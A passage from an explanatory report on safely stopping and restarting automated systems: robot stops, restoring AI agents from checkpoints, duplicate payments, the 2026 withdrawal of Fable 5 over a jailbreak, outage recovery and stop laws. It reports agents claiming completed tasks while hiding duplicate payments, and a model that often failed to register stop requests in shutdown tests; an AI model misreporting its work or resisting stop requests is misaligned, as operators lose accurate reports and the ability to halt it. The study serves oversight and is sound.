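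A later draft, completed in June, addresses what may have happened in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网, it requires a vehicle's onboard system to handle the situation when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. Relying on the onboard system is a better principle than adding more remote assistants, but tests will have to show whether vehicles can find a suitable stopping place without a connection.

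The European Union amended its approval rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026 through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The United Nations approved a global technical regulation on automated driving in June 2026, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026).

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, whose requirements apply from July 2026, emergency officials can tell a robotaxi company to keep its vehicles out of an area, and the company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. This could keep a street clear for fire engines, but it would help less with cars already stuck in a junction, waiting for an assistant.

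### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Many robot arms have brakes that hold their joints in place when the power goes off. A robot that stands on two legs or balances on two wheels has to keep making adjustments to stay upright, so cutting its power usually makes it fall.

Suppose a worker sees the arm of a 1.7-metre-tall humanoid robot moving towards a colleague and presses the stop button on the robot's back. If the button cuts all power immediately, which is a category 0 stop, the arm is no longer driven, but the robot may fall on either person. The robot could also hit anyone close enough to press the button. A wireless button lets people stop the robot from a distance, but the robot then needs a safe response for when the radio connection fails.

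A category 1 stop would let the robot put down the box, crouch or sit, and then switch off. This takes perhaps three seconds, and the motors, balance sensors and control software must all work throughout. This kind of stop may be impossible on stairs, or unsafe if the software is at fault. A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing still with the power on, so a later fault could make it move again or fall.

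A practical design could combine these responses. The stop button would immediately restrict the arms and start a controlled crouch, and an independent timer would cut the power after three seconds even if the robot had not finished crouching. Crouching first reduces the height of any fall, and brakes or dampers in the joints could slow the fall. People would still need to stay at least the robot's height plus its arm reach away, because the crouch can fail.

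The standards do not yet specify which response is best. The general rules for machines require an emergency stop to end with the power off. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay stable. That year, a study group at the engineering association IEEE also called for agreed ways to measure and test the stability of humanoid robots.

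Without an agreed test, two manufacturers can both claim a "safe stop" and mean different things. One may have tested its robot on a level floor with empty hands, and the other on a ramp with a 10 kg load. A buyer should ask for the longest time the robot takes to reach the ground, the area it can hit on the way down, and the postures from which the controlled stop does not work.

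## Restarting an agent from saved state

An agent's working memory may be lost when its process ends, so whoever restarts the agent usually has to rely on a checkpoint. The checkpoint records the agent's state at an earlier moment, so it doesn't include what the company's bank, suppliers and staff have done since then.

### What a checkpoint contains

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve systems that save and restore agents and found three main designs, which differ in how much they restore.

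| What the checkpoint mainly saves | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and workflow, including finished and pending steps | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files the agent has changed, running programs |
| Project files | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, installed software, files outside the project |
| A whole machine, with its files, memory and running programs | E2B | Records that the harness keeps on another machine |

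The systems also save at different moments. LangGraph saves after each round of steps, CrewAI normally saves when a task is complete, and Hermes saves just before the agent changes a file. E2B takes a snapshot only when the developer's program requests one.

A checkpoint may also omit files or edits that an operator would expect it to include. Hermes skips any file larger than 10 MB. Checkpoints in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do not track files changed by shell commands, according to its documentation. Rewinding the agent can therefore undo an edit made with its editing tool, but not the same edit made with a shell command.

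Even a snapshot of the whole machine leaves out the outside world, so restoring it does not bring back the $4,000.

### Five ways an accurate restore can go wrong

Even if a system restores every saved item correctly, the result may be a combination that never existed before. Wu and colleagues describe five ways this can happen.

The checkpoint may be *incomplete*. Suppose an agent checks a configuration file and records in its workflow that the file is valid. The checkpoint includes the workflow but not the file. After a crash, the harness rebuilds the file from an old template, and the agent uses it without checking it again.

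Parts of the saved state may be inconsistent with each other. For example, an agent repairs a security flaw in a program, and the repaired version passes its tests. A restore then brings back the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the repair. The agent submits the flawed program because the restored conversation includes the passing test results.

The saved state may depend on external conditions that have since changed. For example, an agent keeps a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company and is removed from the list, but a restore brings back the old list, and the agent sends the next document to the former employee.

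The agent may *choose differently on replay*. For example, an agent might run a random sample of tests on new software and find a defect, but crash before recording the result. After it is restored, it might draw a different sample, miss the defect and release the software.

Finally, a restore can leave an *unrecorded external effect*. Suppose an agent asks a cloud service for a new access credential and crashes before recording it. The restored agent requests another one, leaving the first credential valid but untracked.

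To measure how often these failures occur, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 executions in total. They restored each execution from a randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the later steps where necessary. AI agents looked for the failures, and the researchers then checked every case by hand. The table gives the number of executions with each failure, and one execution can have several.

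| System (347 executions each) | Incomplete state | Inconsistent state | Stale external conditions | Different choices on replay | Unrecorded effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All | 1,166 (67%) | 489 (28%) | 198 (11%) | 1,174 (68%) | 40 (2%) |

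E2B's snapshots of the whole machine eliminated the first two failures, but half of its executions still took a different path on replay. Hermes and Cline save files and some of the conversation, so the two can become inconsistent. Cline even lets users restore one without the other.

The researchers counted any difference that could make the task fail or change its outcome, whether or not it did. Choosing the checkpoint at random probably raised the numbers, because an operator would normally use the latest one and have less work to repeat. But unrecorded effects were rare mainly because few benchmark tasks involved outside services. They could be much more common for an invoice agent, which uses an outside service all day.

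Some of the failures are easy to reduce. The saved states contained 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on context, most often "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). A harness that saves "4 December, 10:00" instead of "now" avoids one source of stale conditions. Saving the exact procedure and the test for success also gives a restored agent less room to choose a different path.

Unrecorded effects are harder to prevent, because the harness can fail whether it saves its progress before or after an action. Wu and colleagues tested both orders with 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. When the workflow acted first, 90 of the 96 went wrong, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded first, 93 went wrong, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Because every test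 included an interruption at the worst moment, these numbers do not estimate how often the problem occurs.

### A payment that arrives late

The obvious remedy is to check with the bank before paying again. The following sequence shows how this can fail:

1. At 10:00:00, the agent sends a payment of $4,000.
2. At 10:00:30, the request times out without an answer.
3. At 10:00:35, the agent looks at the bank's list of payments and does not find it.
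4. At 10:00:40, the agent pays again, and the bank confirms the payment.
5. At 10:01:30, the bank carries out the first request, which had been delayed on the way.

The supplier now has $8,000, even though the agent was careful and the bank's list was accurate at 10:00:35. A restarted agent can make the same mistake if the first request is still on its way when the harness restores the checkpoint.

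*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking can rule this out unless there is a known limit on the delay. The proof compares a case where the first request is lost, so the bank will never carry it out, with a case where the request is only slow. Until the slow payment appears on the bank's list, the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases: a timeout, followed by a list without the payment.

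Now suppose the agent follows a rule that always gets the supplier paid within an hour when the request is lost. It must then pay again within that hour. If the slow request takes longer than an hour to appear, the agent can't yet tell it from a lost one, so it pays again, and the supplier is paid twice when the first payment arrives. Extending the limit to a day doesn't help, because a request could take longer than a day.

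If the bank guarantees that it will carry out or discard every request within, say, two minutes, the agent can wait two minutes plus the time a payment takes to appear on the list, then check the list to find out whether the payment was made. Without that guarantee, an agent that relies only on checking will sometimes pay twice or leave the supplier unpaid.

Li's second result is that an *idempotency key* solves the problem. The key is a label on a request that lets the receiving service carry out the request at most once, however often it arrives. The agent sends the $4,000 payment with the label "invoice 1182, payment 1" and repeats the request with the same label until the bank confirms the payment.

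Every copy of the request has the same key, including the slow one, so the bank carries out at most one of them. The agent keeps sending copies until it receives a confirmation, so the bank carries out at least one. The bank therefore makes the payment exactly once. It must remember the key for as long as a copy might still arrive, and must return the original result when it receives a repeat. If a request contains a batch of payments and the bank stops partway through, a repeat must continue from that point.

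### How often agents repeat an action

Li also tested how agents handle uncertain outcomes. The experiment used six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Nine models from five companies carried out ordinary tasks on them, such as charging customers and announcing a release. The simulator introduced twelve types of fault, including timeouts before and after an action, delayed requests and requests that the network delivered twice. Some runs used a minimal harness, and others used one of three commercial or open-source harnesses. Across 25,930 runs, Li compared the agents' actions with a complete record of what the services had done.

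The results for the six strongest models depended mainly on the fault:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but reported a server error | Error | 8% |
| It was still on its way when it timed out | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

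The models handled the lost confirmation well because they checked before trying again, but two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those episodes. This rate applies only when the fault occurs, so it does not show how often an agent makes duplicate payments in ordinary use.

In the episodes with a delayed request, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending it created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a list that took a while to update. They waited for the documented update time, counting from the error, but the first request had not yet reached the service.

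When agents had no list to check, they usually asked a human operator, and 13% of the episodes with an uncertain outcome ended in a duplicate, compared with about 30% when a list was available. An incomplete check can be worse than none if the agent concludes from it that nothing happened.

In the original services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. Li changed the services so that all eleven did, and repeated the tests with four of the models. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without further instructions, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. There were no duplicates in the 432 attempts in which an agent repeated a delayed request with its original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again.

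The choice of harness made little difference, except when the harness automatically retried failed requests, which can create a duplicate before the model has a chance to check. With automatic retries, everything happened exactly once in 50% of episodes, down from 72% without them.

The agents' own reports usually would not have revealed the problem. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. An operator deciding whether an agent can safely resume should therefore check the bank's records instead of the agent's final message.

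### Keys that change after a restart

The agents in Li's experiment kept their memory throughout the task, so they could reuse a key. A restored agent may have lost the key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that rejected any transfer that reused a reference number. The agent invented a reference, made the transfer, and was then restored to a checkpoint from before the payment. In all ten trials, it invented a new reference after the restore, and the bank accepted the second transfer. No duplicates occurred in ten trials without a restore.

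The test was small and used only one model, but the cause is general. An ordinary program usually repeats a request exactly, but a language model writes it again and may change the wording or numbers, even with settings intended to make its output predictable.

The harness, not the model, should therefore create the key and store it where a restore cannot erase it. It could build the key from the invoice number, as long as a deposit and a final payment on the same invoice get different keys. A key based on the request's wording would fail whenever the model reworded the request.

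A fixed key also helps reveal changes of intention. In Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, reusing a key with different details produces an error. If the restored agent tries to pay $4,200 under the key for the $4,000 payment, the bank refuses, and a person can investigate.

### Comparing the remedies

Several other measures can prevent duplicate effects, but each leaves some cases unsolved.

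| Remedy | What it does for the $4,000 payment | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Effect log | Records the payment outside the checkpoint, so a restore cannot erase it | Whether a request without an answer took effect |
| Idempotency key | Makes it safe to send the same payment again | Services that do not accept keys, and payments that were wrong in the first place |
| Durable execution | Reuses the recorded result of a finished step instead of running the step again | A step that was under way at the crash, or a different request from the restored agent |
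| Reconciliation before resuming | Finds completed payments that are missing from the company's records | Payments still on their way, and services with no list to check |
| Asking a person | Prevents the agent from guessing | Delay, and a person who may have no better information |

An effect log works best if the harness writes to it both before and after each action. *Agent libOS*, a system for running agents (Zhang, 2026), records what it is about to do, sends the request, and then records the outcome. If it crashes between the last two steps, it marks the outcome as unknown rather than assuming that nothing happened or automatically resending the request. If the service provides receipts, it can ask for one.

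This improves on the two orders that Wu and colleagues tested, because the first entry means "about to pay" rather than "paid". If the agent is interrupted after that entry, the record shows that the payment is uncertain instead of hiding a mistake, but someone still has to find out whether the payment was made.

Zheng and colleagues propose checking everything a restored agent tries to do against a log. If the agent repeats a recorded action, the system returns the earlier result instead of running the action again. If the agent tries something different, such as paying another supplier, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. A language model would judge whether two requests mean the same thing, and it could be wrong. The researchers had not built this system.

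Durable execution is an established technique for ordinary software, but "resume" means different things in different agent frameworks. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, compared the documentation and behaviour of five frameworks. CrewAI was documented as not repeating completed work, but the version tested repeated some of it. LangGraph did not repeat recorded work when a run paused and continued, but did repeat it after a real crash. Developers using LlamaIndex Workflows are told to make earlier work safe to repeat. A team that has tested only pausing and continuing therefore does not know what its agent will do after a crash.

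Waiting before reconciliation can work very well when the delay has a short, known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds in Li's tests, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of episodes. With delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%, and the average episode took about 50 minutes. Keys that the harness attached automatically gave the right result in 94% of episodes and took a minute and a half.

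Asking a person worked well in the experiment, where the simulated operator could see exactly what had happened and answered within 15 minutes. A real clerk may have only the same incomplete list as the agent, but can also call the bank.

Remedies can also interfere with each other. Li tested a safeguard that the model was told would check before repeating any request. With it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of the episodes with a delayed request, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The check could not find requests that were still in transit, so it was a worse remedy than asking the operator.

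For actions such as payments, the best combination is a key from the harness and a log outside the checkpoint. If the service does not accept keys, the harness should reconcile its records after any known delay and refer the remaining cases to a person.

### How well restoring works in practice

Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed by Ding and colleagues provide any rollback mechanism. These mechanisms variously restore a stored fact, reverse a partly finished workflow or, most rarely, undo an external effect.

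Many products include checkpoints, but reports from users are discouraging. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature on real work. Only 19 described a full recovery. Resuming from a checkpoint succeeded completely in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. In one case, an undo command reversed the agent's bad edit but also deleted the user's own unsaved changes. In another, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

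Most of the reports came from public lists of software problems, where people rarely write about a restore that worked, so these figures are not failure rates. Logs did better, leading to a full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failing outright, because they let someone work out what had happened and repair it.

Sometimes restoring the agent would not help. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model analysed 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

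The faults also began early, typically less than a fifth of the way through the run, so the latest checkpoint may already contain the fault. An earlier checkpoint is more likely to be free of it but omits more of the payments and messages the agent has sent, so an operator who restores it should expect to reconcile more of them.

### Permissions and approvals that come back

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can give it back authority it should no longer have. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's records. The agent deletes them, and someone later restores the agent from a checkpoint saved just after the approval. The agent then has the approval again and no record of having used it.

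Whether this matters depends on the service that checks the approval. Zheng and colleagues' simulated service accepted a used approval in both trials when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but rejected every attempt to reuse one when it kept its own list of used approvals.

One approval can also lead to several actions if more than one copy of the agent resumes. Khan had several processes resume the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the action, though the person had approved it only once. When a store shared by the processes recorded the approval as used before any of them acted, only one continued.

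Ordinary permissions need similar treatment. *Agent libOS* gives a restored agent only the permissions it had at the checkpoint and that are still valid. If the company lowered the invoice agent's spending limit from $10,000 to $5,000 on Tuesday, restoring Monday's checkpoint should leave the limit at $5,000.

### A restart procedure

For the invoice agent, these findings lead to the following order:

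1. **Decide whether to restore.** The supervisor finds out why the agent stopped. If its plan was wrong, the supervisor corrects the plan or starts a new task. Otherwise, the supervisor chooses a checkpoint from before the fault.
2. **Make sure that only one copy can run.** The harness confirms that the old process and its helpers have ended, disables any scheduled restarts, and claims the run in a shared record.
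3. **Restore without permission to act.** The harness loads the checkpoint but blocks payments and messages. It has read-only access to the bank.
4. **Check the restored state.** The harness confirms that the files, conversation and workflow come from the same moment, and that the current tools and settings are compatible with them.
5. **List every external action since the checkpoint.** The harness takes these from the effect log and marks each one as completed, not sent or unknown. The $4,000 payment is unknown, because the log contains a request but no confirmation.
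6. **Resolve the unknown actions.** If the bank accepts keys, the harness asks for the result or repeats the payment with its original key. If not, it waits for any known maximum delay and then checks the bank's list. A person decides any case that remains unclear.
7. **Update the facts.** The harness replaces old invoice lists, bank details and dates with current ones.
8. **Renew the checks on permissions and approvals.** The harness removes expired or withdrawn permissions and used approvals. It asks for a new approval if the amount, the supplier or another important detail has changed.
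9. **Inform the model.** The harness gives it the original instructions in full, since a summary may omit some, along with the list of completed and unresolved actions.
10. **Resume gradually.** The harness starts the monitor, allows one small payment, and compares the bank's record with its own before releasing the rest of the queue.

The check in step 4 should not depend on the agent's judgment. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, compares tool outputs, database values and digital fingerprints of the restored state with recorded ones, and lets the model act only if they match. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that a rollback may need the earlier configuration, compatible memory formats and the right versions of tools. It also recommends identifying irreversible actions so that the company can put stricter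 controls on them before the agent starts.

The harness checks permissions after reconciliation because reconciliation can take hours, and someone may withdraw an approval meanwhile. If step 6 or 7 requires the harness to resend a payment, it needs to check the permission for that payment first. It should also check the permission for each later payment when sending it, because a permission that was valid at the restart may expire before the agent reaches the end of the queue.

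A company that restarts its agent many times a day cannot ask a supervisor to perform all ten steps each time. The harness can carry out most of them automatically and alert a person only when the state doesn't match, an outcome remains unknown or an approval is missing. If the payment for invoice 1182 is unresolved, the harness can set that invoice aside for a clerk and let the agent continue with the others, provided that none of them depends on whether the $4,000 was paid.

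## Withdrawing an AI service and bringing it back

The restart procedure for the invoice agent depends on its model still being available. Most companies use a model that runs on a provider's servers, and the provider can withdraw it within hours. Before bringing it back, the provider has to decide whether the service is safe to use and can handle all its customers returning at once.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

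Anthropic released its most capable model on 9 June 2026 in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that sent risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of what followed on Friday 12 June. An official said the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

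The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including the many users the order did not cover. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

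Nolan (2026) lists the reported reasons for the order: Amazon's warning, concerns about unauthorised Chinese access, and fears about cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. The government did not publish a specific security finding, so outsiders cannot determine who was right.

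The models came back in stages. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, about 19 days after it went offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents the evidence for bringing the service back. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. However, this judgment covered both the old and new safeguards, so it does not explain why the service was too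 dangerous on 12 June but acceptable on 1 July. The 99% figure applies to a single technique, and none of the published evidence addresses the reported concern about Chinese access.

### What happens to people and programs that depend on the service

When Fable 5 became unavailable, developers found that automated work had stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). No count of the interrupted jobs is known. The model had been public for only three days, which probably limited the damage.

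Some work done by an AI model can't readily be done another way. According to Axios, the payments company Stripe had Fable 5 overhaul a 50-million-line program in an early test. The model finished within a day, while Stripe's engineers would have needed more than two months. If a provider withdraws a model in the middle of such a job, the customer may be left with a half-converted program and no practical way to finish it.

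Even simple work can accumulate quickly. Suppose an agent pays 100 invoices each working day, and the clerk who replaces it can pay only 30. The 12 working days of the Fable 5 outage would leave a backlog of 840 invoices (12 × 70). The company therefore has to decide beforehand which invoices the clerk pays first. Perez proposes a similar legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities, which would have to maintain a defined minimum service without the AI system, such as triaging patients or authorising payments.

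Switching to another model restores the service but can change how it behaves. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to register a stop request more than four times as often as Fable 5 when both could check the request's signature. A company that replaced Fable 5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro overnight could have an agent that was much harder to stop, and might not find out until it tried to stop it. It is safer to choose a second model in advance and regularly run the same tests on both.

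The original model may also behave differently when it returns. Fable 5's new classifier sends more coding requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a company that had tested its agent before the withdrawal needed to test it again in July.

Withdrawing an AI model can distress users who are emotionally attached to it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Some users who had become attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. An ordinary measure of downtime would not have detected the problem, because the replacement was available throughout. The case does not show how common or lasting such distress is.

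China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require providers to notify users before a service ends and to set security requirements in advance for its termination. Notice would help people prepare for a planned retirement but may be impossible in an emergency. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have required a chatbot to suddenly stop replying if a user gave two credible signs of a crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot could not have resumed until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation, and the company could not have described the pause as a punishment.

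### Why a restarted service can fail again

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault disrupted data centres in Northern Virginia run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It began in DynamoDB, a database that other AWS services depend on. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* traces the fault to two programs that update the database's internet addresses. The programs fell out of sync, and one deleted all the address records during a cleanup.

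The main times come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The times for EC2, which rents out virtual servers, come from meetpateltech's summary in *AWS Service Disruption in US-EAST-1 Region*.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB begins to return errors |
| 2:25 a.m. | EC2 begins failing to start new servers |
| 2:40 a.m. | DynamoDB's errors end |
| 5:30 a.m. | Some load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers, begin to lose connections |
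| 10:36 a.m. | EC2 can start new servers again |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2's remaining connection problems end |
| 2:09 p.m. | The load balancers recover |
| 2:20 p.m. | The incident ends |

The database recovered in under three hours, but the incident lasted about 14 and a half, so about 80% of it came after the original fault was fixed.

The program that manages EC2's physical servers holds a *lease* on each one, which it must renew regularly through DynamoDB. Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage* explains that thousands of leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to re-establish them all. According to Resiliency Architect, the work timed out before the manager could finish it and went back into the queue, so the manager made no progress. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart many of the manager's machines. A second backlog of network settings then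 caused delays of two to three hours. Finally, engineers eased the limits over about two and a half hours.

A *metastable failure* is an overload that sustains itself after its original cause is gone. Suppose an AI service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Each client resends its request every 30 seconds until it gets an answer. After a one-minute outage, 42,000 clients are waiting (60 × 700). They send 1,400 requests a second (42,000 ÷ 30) on top of the 700 new ones, so the service receives 2,100 a second and can answer fewer than half.

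If the service answers requests in order of arrival, its queue grows by 1,100 requests a second. After about half a minute, the queue contains 30 seconds of work. From then on, each request is at least 30 seconds old when the service reaches it, and the client has already given up on it and sent another. The service runs at full capacity, but almost all its answers arrive too late to be used, even though normal demand is well within its limit.

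Answering the newest requests first and discarding expired ones would clear most of this backlog in about two minutes, since the number of waiting clients would fall by 300 a second (1,000 − 700). Clients can also help by waiting longer after each failure, with some random variation so that they do not all retry at once. The backlog of requests from robotaxis levels off because a waiting car sends no new ones, but a backlog from software that keeps retrying can keep growing.

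An empty cache can overload a service even without retries. Many AI services cache the results of processing text that appears in many requests, such as an agent's long instructions. If the cache normally halves the work, the example service can answer only 500 requests a second just after a restart, fewer than the 700 it normally receives. The provider should therefore admit only part of the traffic while the cache fills.

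For the first week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers use no more than half of their weekly usage limits on it. A cap like this helps limit demand, though Anthropic did not say it was meant to prevent an overload. The cap does not prevent duplicate payments, so an agent that retries payments during an outage still needs to reuse the same idempotency keys.

### A return-to-service review

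*Return to service* is the decision and procedure that allow a stopped system to operate again. Chemical plants use a *pre-startup safety review* for this purpose. In its leaflet on reopening after the pandemic, AIChE recommends four steps:

1. Record the condition in which staff find the plant, and deal with any differences from what the startup plan assumes.
2. Write or revise the plan, including the order of the steps.
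3. Give refresher training and rehearse the restart if necessary.
4. Start up with *hold points*, planned pauses at which staff check that supporting systems are ready.

An AI provider could ask similar questions. The last column below shows what Anthropic and the government made public about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Question | Process plant | AI service | Return in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
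| Does the team understand the cause? | Reassess hazards, including any that arose during the shutdown | Reproduce the failure and show that the fix prevents it | Anthropic tested the jailbreak and trained a classifier to block it |
| Is the configuration correct? | Walk along the pipes, looking for open ends and wrong valve positions | Compare the model version, instructions, permissions and limits with an approved list | Not published |
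| Are the safeguards active? | Check fire protection, gas detection and bypassed alarms | Send test requests that the filter should block and the monitor should report | CAISI tested the safeguards |
| Does the service start with limited traffic? | Pause at hold points | Admit 1% of traffic, then 10%, with a pause after each increase | Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations first; Fable 5 returned worldwide with a usage cap |
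| Who authorises the return? | A manager with responsibility for the plant | A named person who did not build the fix | The government lifted the controls; Anthropic named no individual |
| What would stop it again? | An officer may stop the startup if anything unexpected happens | Limits set beforehand, such as errors above 2% for five minutes | No published conditions for another withdrawal |

Checking the safeguards would have mattered at Bayer, where staff restarted the unit with interlocks bypassed. Reading a settings page is not enough to check an AI service's safeguards, because a filter can be switched on but disconnected from the traffic it should examine.

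Unlike a plant manager, a provider can replay recorded requests on a copy of the service before any customer uses it. But recorded requests will not reflect changes that customers made during the outage, such as rewriting their instructions for a rival model, so the provider also needs a period with limited live traffic.

Each hold point must last long enough to reveal a rare fault. Suppose the example service admits 1% of its normal traffic, or seven requests a second, and a fault affects one request in 10,000. A five-minute hold covers 2,100 requests, so the fault has only about a 19% chance of occurring. For a 95% chance, the hold must last a little over 70 minutes. A faster increase might be reasonable if the fault would cause only a minor inconvenience and customers urgently need the service.

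The conditions for withdrawing the model again are the least developed part of the Fable 5 case. In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting one. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic promises an immediate response to the most severe jailbreaks but has not specified a score at which it would withdraw a model.

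### What the law requires

The June order was an export-control measure, since the United States has no AI law with a procedure for stopping a running system. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments, and only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible.

| Law | Who must act | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider builds in a means of stopping; the organisation using the system suspends it | Reason to think that the system presents a risk |
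| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, users and providers, at the request of the head of a central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The operator, on a minister's order | An investigation finds a breach of the operator's duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers; authorities may also require a suspension | A serious incident |
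| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider; a regulator may order a suspension | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider; a regulator may order a stop | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes a licence within 96 hours, and the licensee stops using the system | The licensee has removed the system's ability to label AI content |

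None of the forty specifies the order of steps for stopping a service, or who may authorise its return and on what evidence. Only China's 2026 measures address what the operator must preserve. They require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article does not give public authorities the power to use this procedure, and it does not cover restarting the system.

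Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model such as Fable 5 to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a European Union amending law postponed them days before that date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The amending law does not change the wording of Article 14.

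Machinery is no longer under the full high-risk regime. Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* require the Commission to add the corresponding requirements to the EU's separate machinery regulation, so makers of industrial robots will have to look there for their stopping rules.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a defined incident. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating data. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for resuming service.

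Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority renews it. The order would also specify the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that the company has met them. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have known on 12 June what it had to demonstrate. But an authority may not know what conditions to set in the first few hours of an emergency, so the expiry date may be the more useful safeguard at first.

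Developers' own frameworks contain little about stopping a model already in use. In the versions Perez reviewed, current in early October 2026, Anthropic's policy provides for delaying development or deployment in some circumstances, Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model, and OpenAI's provides for halting further development. Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closer, because it requires developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off features, and how long the change would take to reach every part of the service. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 contains no provision for halting a system.

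### How often anyone stops a harmful system

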